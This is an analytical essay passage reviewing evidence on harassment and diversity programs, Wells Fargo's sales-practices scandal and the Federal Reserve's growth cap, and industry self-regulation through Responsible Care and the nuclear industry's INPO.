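Dobbin and Kalev think that employee training backfires because it treats men as suspects. In experiments they cite, men who scored high on a scale of likelihood to harass scored even higher after a session on forbidden behavior. Manager training treats managers as the victim's allies. It resembles bystander training, which teaches people to intervene when they see trouble. Soldiers who had taken such a course were more likely to say four months later that they had stepped in to stop an assault or stalking. But managers, unlike most employees, also have power over other people's conduct, so their training might work better even if both courses used the same tone.

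Retaliation is the proposed reason that grievance procedures fail. In one survey of federal workers, 66% of those who had complained said they suffered for it, a slightly higher share than among women who reported assaults in the US military. Complaints seldom led to the harasser's removal or transfer. Women who complained also had worse careers and health afterwards than women who kept quiet, though this may be partly because the worst harassment is the most likely to prompt a complaint.

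Few victims file complaints, so it isn't obvious how retaliation against those who do could reduce the number of women managers across a whole company. It would have to persuade other women to leave too, or discourage them from seeking promotion. That could happen in a small workplace where everyone knows what happened to the last person who complained, but the workforce data can't show whether it does.

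Dobbin and Kalev suggest alternatives, including an ombudsperson who hears complaints in confidence and explains the options, and an online system that holds a victim's report until someone else names the same harasser. Both resemble the US military's use of restricted reports and anonymous descriptions of suspects. Dobbin and Kalev do not estimate how well either works in companies.

Kalev and colleagues explain the success of committees and diversity staff by citing the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that an organization pursuing a specialized goal should appoint specialists and give them authority. When diversity is everyone's job, managers with production targets will neglect it. A committee drawn from several departments can review hiring, propose changes and check whether they happened.

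Holding individual managers accountable worked much less well. Employers who rated managers on diversity saw modest gains for white women and losses for Black men. The US military's review commission made a similar recommendation, that commanders' evaluations cover the climate in their units. The corporate results suggest that this may not do much by itself. Direct evidence on accountability is also very recent. According to *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026), no earlier field experiment had tested whether accountability reduces workplace discrimination.

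### Counting women managers to measure harassment

The number of women in management directly measures whether a diversity program achieves its aim, but it measures harassment only indirectly. Dobbin and Kalev defend using it to evaluate harassment programs, arguing that the direct measures are worse. Training teaches people to recognize harassment, so complaints can rise even when the program works. Surveys may miss harassment in the workplaces where it is most common, because people there come to deny it. Harassment often makes women quit, so a program that reduces it should increase the number of women who become or remain managers.

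Survey research by Folke and Rickne, summarized by FREE Policy Briefs, provides some independent support for a link between harassment and the number of women. It found that both women and men report more harassment in workplaces where their own sex is in the minority. But the causation could run the other way, with harassment falling because more women have been hired.

Dobbin and Kalev also tested one rival explanation, that managers may have learned from harassment training that the company wants more women promoted. If so, diversity training for managers should have had the same effect, and it didn't. This makes it more likely that the effect came from something specific to the harassment training, though it doesn't show that harassment fell.

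A bigger difficulty is that a program can reduce harassment and still harm women's careers. Some Canadian servicewomen felt isolated during Operation Honour because male colleagues were afraid to interact with them. If training makes men in a company avoid women in the same way, harassment may fall while women lose the mentors and contacts they need for promotion. Someone using Dobbin and Kalev's measure would be right that the program had hurt women but would mistake the harm for a failure to reduce harassment.

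The evidence is therefore stronger that employee training and grievance procedures sometimes hurt women's careers than that they increase harassment. Surveys of federal workers show no sign that the programs reduced harassment. In 1980, when training and complaint procedures were almost unknown in the federal government, 42% of women said they had experienced at least one of six forms of harassment in the past two years. By 1987 three-quarters of federal workers had taken training, but the figure was still 42%, and in 1994 it was 44%. Greater awareness may have hidden some improvement, even though the surveys asked about specific behavior.

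### Experiments on training

In *The mixed effects of online diversity training*, Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned individual employees to different courses, which avoided the problem of companies choosing their own programs. A global company invited 10,983 salaried staff to take an hour-long online course, and 3,016 began it. Some learned about stereotypes, took a test of their unconscious associations and practiced ways to counter bias. Others took a course of the same length and style about listening and making colleagues feel safe to speak up.

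At the end of the hour, those who had learned about bias were more supportive of women, more willing to admit that they were as biased as other people, and more likely to choose inclusive responses to workplace scenarios. These differences were small, between 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations, and some participants may have given the answers they thought were expected.

The company then measured conduct through three programs that seemed unrelated to the course. Over the next few months it asked employees to nominate colleagues for informal mentoring over coffee, to recognize a colleague's excellence, and to talk on the phone with a new hire, who was randomly described as a man or a woman. The course had no significant overall effect on how employees treated women in any of the three programs. Women in the United States nominated more women for coffee, about one extra for every five women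 who took the course, but mainly because they sought out senior colleagues for advice. Racial minorities received more recognition, mostly from other minority colleagues. The course seems to have encouraged people who already had reason to worry about bias, while barely changing the behavior of men and white employees.

An implicit bias class for New York police also raised awareness, with no detectable change in enforcement. Chang and colleagues, however, found no backlash, possibly because their course was voluntary and the staff already had fairly progressive views.

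In *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring* (2025), Arslan, Chang and colleagues tested a much shorter training, delivered closer to the hiring decision. An engineering company with about 100,000 employees randomly assigned its managers to groups. Managers in one group received an email just before they chose whom to interview, with a seven-minute video in which two senior executives asked them to consider candidates whose backgrounds were missing from their team. The researchers analyzed 10,433 job openings, whether or not the manager had watched the video. Women were 12% more likely to make the shortlist than in a group whose managers got no email, though the increase in women hired was not statistically significant. Foreign nationals were 13% more likely to make the shortlist and 20% more likely to get the job, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

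The timing may have made the difference, since nobody had to remember a course from months earlier. Managers may also have just done what two executives asked, in which case the effect could disappear when the executives stop asking. A third group got a similar video about building effective teams that never mentioned diversity. Its results did not differ significantly from those of the group with no email or, for most outcomes, from those of the diversity group, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explicit appeal to diversity mattered.

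Experiments on harassment itself are much rarer. Folke, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Attitudes to Combat Sexual Harassment*, tested the effect of a few lines of information on 949 Norwegian military recruits, who lived in 195 rooms during an eight-week boot camp. In a long survey on arrival, recruits in randomly chosen rooms learned that many earlier recruits thought sexual jokes could count as harassment, and that women did as well as men on military skills tests. Tolerance of harassment fell by 0.45 standard deviations at once and was still down by 0.23 at the end of the camp, with no sign of a backlash among the most tolerant men. Women in those rooms reported about a third less harassment by roommates, a drop of 4 percentage points, but there were so few cases that this could easily have been chance.

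The information may also have made women more likely to notice and remember harassment, which would hide part of any real decline. FREE Policy Briefs' *Combating tolerance for sexual harassment with information* (2026) recommends that future experiments allow for this. Sharma's *Tackling Sexual Harassment* shows one way to do so. In Delhi colleges, Sharma randomly assigned men to awareness training that included empathy exercises, then collected reports of harassment from women in their classes. Harassment fell for up to three years. The men's own views of harassment changed less than their beliefs about how strongly other people disapproved of it.

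Sharma's result is the best evidence against the idea that training potential harassers usually backfires. The participants were students in Delhi rather than employees of American companies, and the course differed from a lecture on forbidden acts. But together with the Norwegian trial, the result suggests that the older corporate courses failed because of their content and teaching methods, and that companies shouldn't give up on training non-managers.

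### What a policy is worth in court

American companies have a legal reason to keep even the programs with the worst results. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in two cases that antiharassment policies and complaint procedures could help protect employers from liability for harassment. By then many judges were already accepting such measures without examining them, as Edelman's theory predicts. Krieger and colleagues found that federal trial judges did so in 20% to 30% of discrimination opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35% by 1999. In appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. An employee's chances of winning fell nearly as much when a judge accepted a policy without examining it as when a judge examined it and found it adequate.

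Krieger and colleagues describe an extreme example from 2000, *Leopold v. Baccarat*. An employee said her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy required her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. She testified that she and several coworkers had been too afraid to use it. The court acknowledged the defects but ruled for the company, observing that "any reasonable policy will do."

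It is fair to expect employees to complain internally first, since a company can't fix a problem it doesn't know about, but only if complaining is reasonably safe. The retaliation figures suggest that it often isn't. Judges can also examine how a company applies its rules without becoming experts in management. In a 1986 case, *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light*, the company said its rule against employing relatives prevented it from promoting a woman whose husband worked there. The court found that the company had ignored the rule for many men whose wives worked there, and she won.

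## Wells Fargo's ethics rules and sales targets

The written policies of Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, gave little cause for concern. The bank prohibited opening accounts without the customer's permission, trained employees in sales ethics, ran a hotline for complaints and fired employees it caught breaking the rules. In a 2012 statement of its values, it wrote, "We start with what the customer needs." Yet over about 15 years, thousands of employees provided millions of accounts or products under false pretenses or without consent, as the bank admitted in a settlement announced in the Justice Department's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations* (2020).

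The fullest account of how the misconduct happened is *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the Independent Directors of the Board of Wells Fargo. For the report, a law firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors had an interest in blaming managers, and a critique published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), described such inquiries as only nominally independent. But the bank later admitted to prosecutors that unrealistic sales goals and pressure from managers had led to the misconduct, so the report's main finding doesn't depend on the directors' word.

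### What the targets rewarded

Wells Fargo's branch network, called the Community Bank, set goals for how many products its staff should sell and raised those goals nearly every year. Senior managers expected only about half the regions to meet them. Regions passed the goals down to branches and individual bankers, and frequent rankings let everyone see who was behind. Some managers called their branches several times a day to ask about sales.

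In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a $250 bonus for the quarter, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. But employees caught cheating seldom mentioned the bonuses and talked much more about pressure from supervisors. Many of the bank's employees feared for their jobs. This evidence comes mostly from 1,341 investigation files that the lawyers did not choose at random, and people who have just admitted to misconduct have a reason to blame their boss. But the bank's own investigators had reached the same conclusion years earlier.

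The best evidence that the targets mattered comes from Jump into January, a campaign in which the bank set higher daily sales goals. Every year from 2008, customers were less likely to put money into accounts opened in January than into those opened in an average month. The ethics code did not change in January. Customers' habits after the holidays could explain part of the difference, but many regional leaders also complained about the campaign. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank, kept it until 2013. One witness said Tolstedt was "scared to death" that ending it would hurt sales for the whole year.

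The share of new Wells Fargo accounts that customers funded fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, while allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. The funding figures are stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone filing a complaint.

Some employees used further deception to get around the bank's safeguards. At one point a new account needed a $100 deposit to count as a sale, so some employees moved money into it from the customer's other accounts, a practice known as simulated funding. Others entered false phone numbers so that the bank couldn't reach customers for its satisfaction surveys.

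The suspect accounts added little to the bank's results. Removing all of them would have lowered its headline measure, products per household, by at most 0.04 from around 6.

### Warnings and dismissals

In 2002 Wells Fargo discovered that nearly all the staff of a Colorado branch had cheated during a sales promotion and some had issued debit cards without customers' consent. It dismissed several people, then got an exception from its insurer so it wouldn't have to fire almost everyone else. A task force decided to "better educate our team members about gaming," the bank's word for cheating on sales, and to hold them strictly accountable. The response had most of the usual elements of a conduct campaign but didn't change the sales model.

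In a report two years later, an internal investigator warned that gaming cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The investigator concluded that employees felt they could not meet the goals honestly and feared losing their jobs if they missed them, and recommended reducing or eliminating the goals and ending threats to fire people who fell short. Two other banks had far fewer dismissals for cheating after changing their incentives. The chief auditor and a senior employment lawyer received the report, but the task force left its contents out of the memorandum it sent to Tolstedt. She already understood the danger, though, and wrote in an email that year that rewarding bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble."

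Another internal team recommended in 2012 that the bank stop raising sales goals. Managers lowered the 2013 goals slightly, but they were still out of reach, and the team's work mainly led to more ethics training and better monitoring. Headquarters rarely overruled the Community Bank. Republican staff on the House Financial Services Committee later criticized this deference to division heads, whom the bank told to "run it like you own it."

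Meanwhile the bank fired about 1,000 people a year, or 1% of the Community Bank's workforce, for sales violations. John Stumpf, the chief executive, took this to mean that the other 99% were behaving properly. But the 1% included only those the bank had caught, and their replacements faced the same goals. From January 2011 to March 2016 the bank dismissed about 5,300 people. Almost all the managers among them worked in branches. Only nine people above branch manager resigned or were dismissed over sales misconduct between 2011 and 2015.

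The dismissals reassured the bank's auditors. In December 2013 they rated its system for detecting sales violations "Effective," later explaining that the bank was finding, investigating and firing offenders. They did not ask why there were so many offenders. That year they also rated the Community Bank's culture "Strong." The dismissals punished the people who lost their jobs but only gave the appearance of fixing the problem.

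Most of the change came after outsiders became involved. The Los Angeles Times exposed the practices in late 2013, and the city attorney of Los Angeles sued in May 2015. That month, directors asked for the total number of dismissals, and managers gave them a presentation that mentioned only 230. The directors learned the real total in September 2016, when the bank settled with the city and two federal regulators for $185 million. Five days later, the bank announced that it would abolish product sales goals in its branches, 12 years after its own investigator suggested doing so.

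Nobody knows exactly how many accounts were fake. The directors cited 1,534,280 deposit accounts that might have involved simulated funding. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* gives up to 2.1 million unauthorized accounts, and Banking Dive later put the number at roughly 3.5 million.

The board eventually dismissed five senior Community Bank executives, including Tolstedt, and took back or withheld more than $180 million in pay from senior leaders, almost as much as the bank's 2016 settlement.

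### The cap on growth

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. The Fed had never imposed this kind of penalty before, according to Reuters (2026). The bank could still accept deposits and make loans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018). But if one part grew, another had to shrink. The bank also agreed to replace four directors. The Fed criticized Stephen Sanger, who had chaired the directors' inquiry, for his earlier performance as lead independent director.

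The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) set out how the bank could get the cap lifted:

1. Within 60 days, the bank had to submit plans for better oversight by its board and better management of compliance and operational risks.
2. The Fed had to accept the plans in writing.
3. The bank had to carry them out, and outside experts acceptable to the Fed had to review the work.
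4. The Fed had to be satisfied with that review and confirm that the bank had met every condition.

The rest of the order would remain in force after that, and it required a second outside review of whether the improvements worked and would last.

The order called for the first review by September 30, 2018, and Wells Fargo (2018) said it was confident of meeting the requirements. But *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the House Financial Services Committee's majority staff, says the bank kept submitting materially incomplete plans despite consistent feedback from Fed staff. The Fed kept the cap in place rather than accept a weak plan as a sign of good intentions. By March 2020, two years into the order, the bank still had no fully satisfactory plan.

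The same investigation found that key leaders had focused on getting the cap lifted instead of fixing the weaknesses behind it. In March 2019 Tim Sloan, who had succeeded Stumpf, told Congress that the bank was complying with plans required by two other regulators. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), promptly said it was still disappointed with the bank's performance. The next day the bank disclosed that Sloan's pay for 2018 was $18.4 million, including a $2 million performance bonus. He announced his departure later that month.

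The Fed lifted the cap on June 3, 2025. According to the Federal Reserve (2025), the bank had met all the conditions, and both outside reviewers and Fed staff had assessed its governance and risk management. The announcement included no figures on how often customers were still being harmed, so the public evidence of reform is mostly the judgment of people who examined the bank's systems. The Fed ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after the second outside review (Federal Reserve, 2026).

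### Why a cap can do more than a fine

Comparing each penalty with Wells Fargo's profits gives a sense of how large it was for the bank. The bank earned $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2018, after an $800 million charge for that year's penalties (Wells Fargo, 2018). Without the charge, it would have earned about $61 million a day, and the table uses that rate throughout.

| Sanction | Cost | Days of profit |
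|---|---|---|
| 2016 settlement over fake accounts | $185 million | 3 |
| 2018 penalties over risk management | $1 billion | 16 |
| 2020 settlement over fake accounts | $3 billion | 49 |
| Growth cap, the bank's estimate for 2018 | $300–400 million | 5–7 |

The last figure, from Schroeder and LaCapra (2018), *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*, is surprisingly small. Seven years at that rate would total $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion, less than the 2020 settlement. The true cost was probably higher, because each year the bank fell further behind the size it would otherwise have reached.

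The main advantage of a growth cap over a fine is that the cap continues until the bank reforms. A fine costs the bank the same whether or not it changes anything afterward. Under the cap, the bank lost growth every quarter it went without an acceptable plan, and it could not pay to end the restriction. A bank is more likely to keep an expensive promise when breaking it costs more. The cap also limited the very thing the bank's leaders had put ahead of controlling risk.

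Private criticism had accomplished much less than the cap. House majority staff found that from 2013 to 2017 the Fed sent the bank confidential letters about its risk management, without success. But the cap was public as well as expensive, so the effect of the expense can't be separated from the effect of embarrassment.

### Slow, costly and not the only cause

The bank had abolished its sales goals 16 months before the cap, so the cap did not end them. The signs of misconduct had also been improving since 2013. By 2016 customers were funding more than 95% of new accounts, and far fewer employees were losing their jobs over sales violations. The cap was meant to repair the wider system that had let the problem grow for so long.

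New management may explain much of that repair. The bank made little headway under Sloan, and in March 2020 the OCC (2020) blamed "previous management" for the delays. In the same statement, the agency said it was encouraged by the new chief executive, Charles Scharf, according to regreport.info's *House Financial Services report faults regulators, Wells Fargo for poor response* (2020). The cap was not enough by itself, but it gave Scharf a strong reason to put compliance first, and pressure from regulators had helped push out the people he and the new directors replaced.

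Fed governor Michael Barr credited management, the board and strict supervision, and warned that the bank would continue to need all three, as quoted in regreport.info's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). Crediting all three seems fairest, because the evidence can't show how much each contributed when there is only one capped bank and no comparable bank that had new management without a cap.

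The objection about cost is stronger, because a cap also hurts shareholders and borrowers who had no part in the misconduct, and this one lasted more than seven years. The bank caused much of the early delay. But while the cap was in force, customers were still waiting for the bank to put other problems right. In December 2022 it agreed to pay a $1.7 billion civil penalty over auto loans, mortgages and deposit accounts. Most of those matters had been outstanding for several years, according to Wells Fargo (2022).

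The bank has grown since the cap ended. By March 2026 it had about $2.1 trillion in assets and, for the first time in roughly 15 years, no public consent orders, according to InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo shakes off last Fed consent order after decade-long regulatory cleanup* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, its average loans and deposits were both 11% higher than a year earlier, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026). Revenue from auto loans, one of the businesses covered by the 2022 penalty, rose 33%. Profit rose less, from $5.59 billion to $5.95 billion, according to *Wells Fargo profit rises on robust loan growth, interest income* (Shetti, 2026). Its shares had still fallen more than 10% that year by mid-October, amid a wider sell-off in bank stocks.

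## Two industries that regulated themselves: chemicals and nuclear power

The Federal Reserve could cap Wells Fargo's growth because it had legal power over the bank. A trade association has no such power over its members, who pay its dues and can leave. Yet industries often promise to police themselves, usually after a disaster at one company has damaged the whole industry's reputation. American chemical makers did so after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and nuclear utilities did so after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Both programs are possible models for a standards body for AI developers. Researchers have measured the chemical program far more thoroughly, but the nuclear one has the better reputation.

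### What Responsible Care required

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% in ten years. Polls showed that most people who didn't live near a plant couldn't tell one chemical company from another, so even careful companies suffered when others had accidents. The program was meant to improve the whole industry's image by improving members' safety and environmental performance. By 2000, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

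Every member of the association had to take part. The program had ten principles, such as reporting hazards promptly and responding to community concerns, and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, emergency planning and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. But *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that they set no standards for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and let each company decide how much. A company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

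Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the form. From the mid-1990s they could also volunteer for a review by a team that included managers from other chemical companies. Reviewers checked that a company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could see it. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that about half of the members had been reviewed by July 2000.

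The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the program, but it said it had never expelled one. Some companies reportedly resigned under pressure. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Part of the reason was that antitrust law limits how far competitors can go in punishing each other. The association also depended on its members for money.

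Outsiders found it hard to get even the information that members had promised to share. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization, telephoned 192 participating facilities and asked nine questions about their policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, two years after the association introduced peer review across the program, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the required information.

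### Free riding

A program like this invites free riding, because a better reputation for the chemical industry helps every chemical company, including those that did nothing to earn it. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) distinguishes companies that stay out from "laggards," which join but don't make the effort.

Laggards that join probably do more damage than small companies that stay out, which attract little attention. A laggard gets the same badge as the companies that are trying, so the public learns less from the badge. Membership also offers some legal protection, because a company sued after an accident can argue that it followed the industry's accepted practice. This protection matters most to companies with dirty or dangerous plants, so a program that doesn't screen its members may attract the worst performers, and they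 may feel less pressure to improve once they join.

Large companies such as Dow and DuPont still have a reason to stay in the program. They account for so much of the industry's reputation that they gain from improving it even when others free ride.

### Who joined, and what happened to pollution

King and Lenox tested whether this was a real problem using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their toxic emissions. From 1987 to 1996, they followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were in Responsible Care in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

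A pound of one chemical can be far more harmful than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity. They divided the weight of each chemical emitted by the smallest accidental release that requires an emergency response. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

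By this measure, members were dirtier than comparable firms when the program began, and more of their production was in dirty branches of the industry. Big firms and well-known brands were also more likely to join. So the program attracted companies with a good reputation to protect as well as companies with a poor record. Members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

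From 1990 to 1996, members improved their scores more slowly than nonmembers. The difference was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. It was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own past, but few firms joined or left during the period, so that test had little statistical power. They found no sign that membership sped up improvement.

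A member that looked only at its own emissions could easily have missed this, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. But nonmembers' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than two. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped nonmembers more, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to them. If so, comparing the two groups makes Responsible Care look worse than it was. Lenox credited the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

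A more serious problem is that companies chose whether to join, and those that found it hard to cut pollution may have joined to get help. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by relying on the fact that a company joins on behalf of all its plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has already done some of the work. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for a reason unrelated to conditions there. Comparing plants like that one with similar plants outside the program should show the program's own effect.

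An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found no reduction in pollution relative to plant size, and in some analyses members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7% to 9% compared with that of similar nonmembers. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, while pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year.

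The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't help it reduce pollution in Louisiana. That is questionable, since large companies presumably share techniques among their plants. But if they do, the error would make Responsible Care look better than it was, so it can't explain the unfavorable result. The size of the increase is uncertain because it changed so much between versions. The evidence that the early program failed to cut pollution is much stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

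### Fewer accidents

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that participation prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar nonmembers, they estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be about 15% on the same base. Even the smaller reduction would have saved an estimated $180 million a year.

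These estimates differ too much to show how well the program worked, but both suggest it helped. One likely reason for the contrast with pollution is that a company suffers much of the harm from an explosion itself, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. An explosion may kill workers, destroy equipment and stop production for months. A code that spreads good safety practices therefore helps companies do what they already want to do. Accidents also bring bad publicity, which the program was created to prevent.

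The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues studied the years 1995 to 2010 with a similar method and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the program worked mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### Outside auditors

In 2002 the association decided to require outside certification. An official told the Duke Chronicle that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later said that a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping the program achieve its promise.

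Accredited auditing firms now had to examine each company's headquarters and some of its plants. Members had to complete the first round between 2005 and 2007 and renew their certification every three years. The auditors checked that a company had a system for setting, reviewing and meeting environmental and safety goals. The certified standards still did not require any particular level of environmental performance (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

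That draft had tentatively found that certification reduced emissions. The published version, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

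These results suggest that an outside audit is not enough by itself. The auditors may have been honest and thorough and still made little difference, because they checked whether a company had a management system. This is the means–ends problem again, since a company can run such a system faithfully without polluting less. The program also had less left to do, because by 2002 laws and regulations covered 75% of its original activities, up from 13% in 1988. Li and colleagues add that companies may already have been following the safety requirements out of self-interest. We can therefore learn little from these studies about what auditors could achieve if they measured emissions and a bad result had consequences.

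### A code with expulsions

Chemical distributors, which buy from the manufacturers and sell to other businesses, took their own code more seriously. Their association adopted it in 1991 and soon suspended several companies that missed the deadline for assessing themselves. In 1995 it removed three companies that refused to let an outside firm verify their policies. In 1998 it voted to require on-site audits by outsiders, and it removed nine more companies that refused them. By April 2000 the auditors had completed more than 120 inspections and found that three companies needed another. The association did not publish the names of the companies it had removed.

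Distributors accepted this because their suppliers were pressing them. Responsible Care required chemical makers to check how distributors handled their products, and a manufacturer could stop doing business with a careless one. Distributors were also tired of a different audit for each supplier, so a single shared audit saved them trouble. Chemical companies apparently found it easier to discipline their business partners than each other. Nash describes a study of 16 mid-sized chemical companies in which every company had begun auditing its carriers, even though some said Responsible Care had changed little inside their own plants.

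Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programs, using data on more than 4,000 firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. In Lenox's summary, dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programs, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programs that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that didn't comply. Four programs are too few to show that expulsions were the reason. Even if they were, the result concerns which firms joined, and a program can keep polluters out without making any member cleaner. Customers could still use membership in such a program to identify cleaner firms.

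### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after equipment failures and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The other utilities realized that one more accident could turn the country against all of them, which is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his classic history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

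Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO, which works roughly as follows:

1. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced employees from other utilities visits each plant. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work, interview staff and examine equipment.
2. INPO gives the plant a grade and sends a detailed report to the utility's chief executive. It does not publish either one.
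3. At a private annual meeting, chief executives hear how one another's plants did, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses it endangers.
4. The utilities' mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums, so a poor grade also costs money.

Peer inspectors have some advantages over company managers and government officials. They run reactors themselves, so they know what a well-run control room looks like and can suggest methods that worked at their own plants. They also have a personal interest in being strict. Responsible Care held thousands of meetings a year where members could share experiences and embarrass laggards, but it relied on companies' reports about themselves.

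INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to close. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet." By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice chosen to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO therefore doesn't need the power to close a plant, as long as utilities believe it might call in the NRC.

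### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested this arrangement. INPO's inspectors found problems in operations, maintenance, radiation protection and housekeeping, and caught several operators reading unauthorized material. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert's *Peach Bottom chronology* reports a total of 431 shortfalls, 141 of them involving staff performance. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the utility's chairman that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low." Pate feared that poor radiation controls could spread contamination beyond the site, and warned that the pattern would not change until the chairman acted.

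The NRC closed the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The utility's chairman and president both left the following year, and the plant stayed closed until 1989.

INPO's inspections clearly found the problems. Pate's letter was far blunter than anything Wells Fargo's auditors told their board, and he blamed the company's leaders instead of the operators. But a utility could still ignore that kind of criticism for a long time. The episode supports Rees's view that INPO needed the NRC behind it, and suggests that the threat of a shutdown is most useful when companies have seen the regulator carry it out.

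### What the safety record can show

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. These shutdowns are a useful measure because each one means something went wrong badly enough to trigger the safety systems. Workers' exposure to radiation also fell. In 1980, reactors produced about 56% of the electricity they could have generated, and in 2000 they produced 88%, though this measures good operation more than safety.

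It is very hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC also tightened its rules on training, equipment and emergency planning after Three Mile Island. Operators gained experience, and utilities earned more when their reactors kept running. All American reactors are covered by INPO, so there is no outside group to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study Responsible Care partly for this reason, since nearly all firms in other concentrated industries tend to adopt a program at the same time. The case for INPO therefore rests on Rees's account of how it changed utilities and on the timing of the improvement, which is weaker evidence than the comparisons available for chemicals.

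INPO has also missed serious dangers. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin layer of stainless steel still held back the high-pressure coolant. The corrosion had been going on for years, and INPO had inspected the plant during that time. The NRC did no better. It had asked for an inspection by the end of 2001 but then let the owner keep the reactor running until February 2002. Each organization may have been reassured by knowing that the other was also inspecting the plant.

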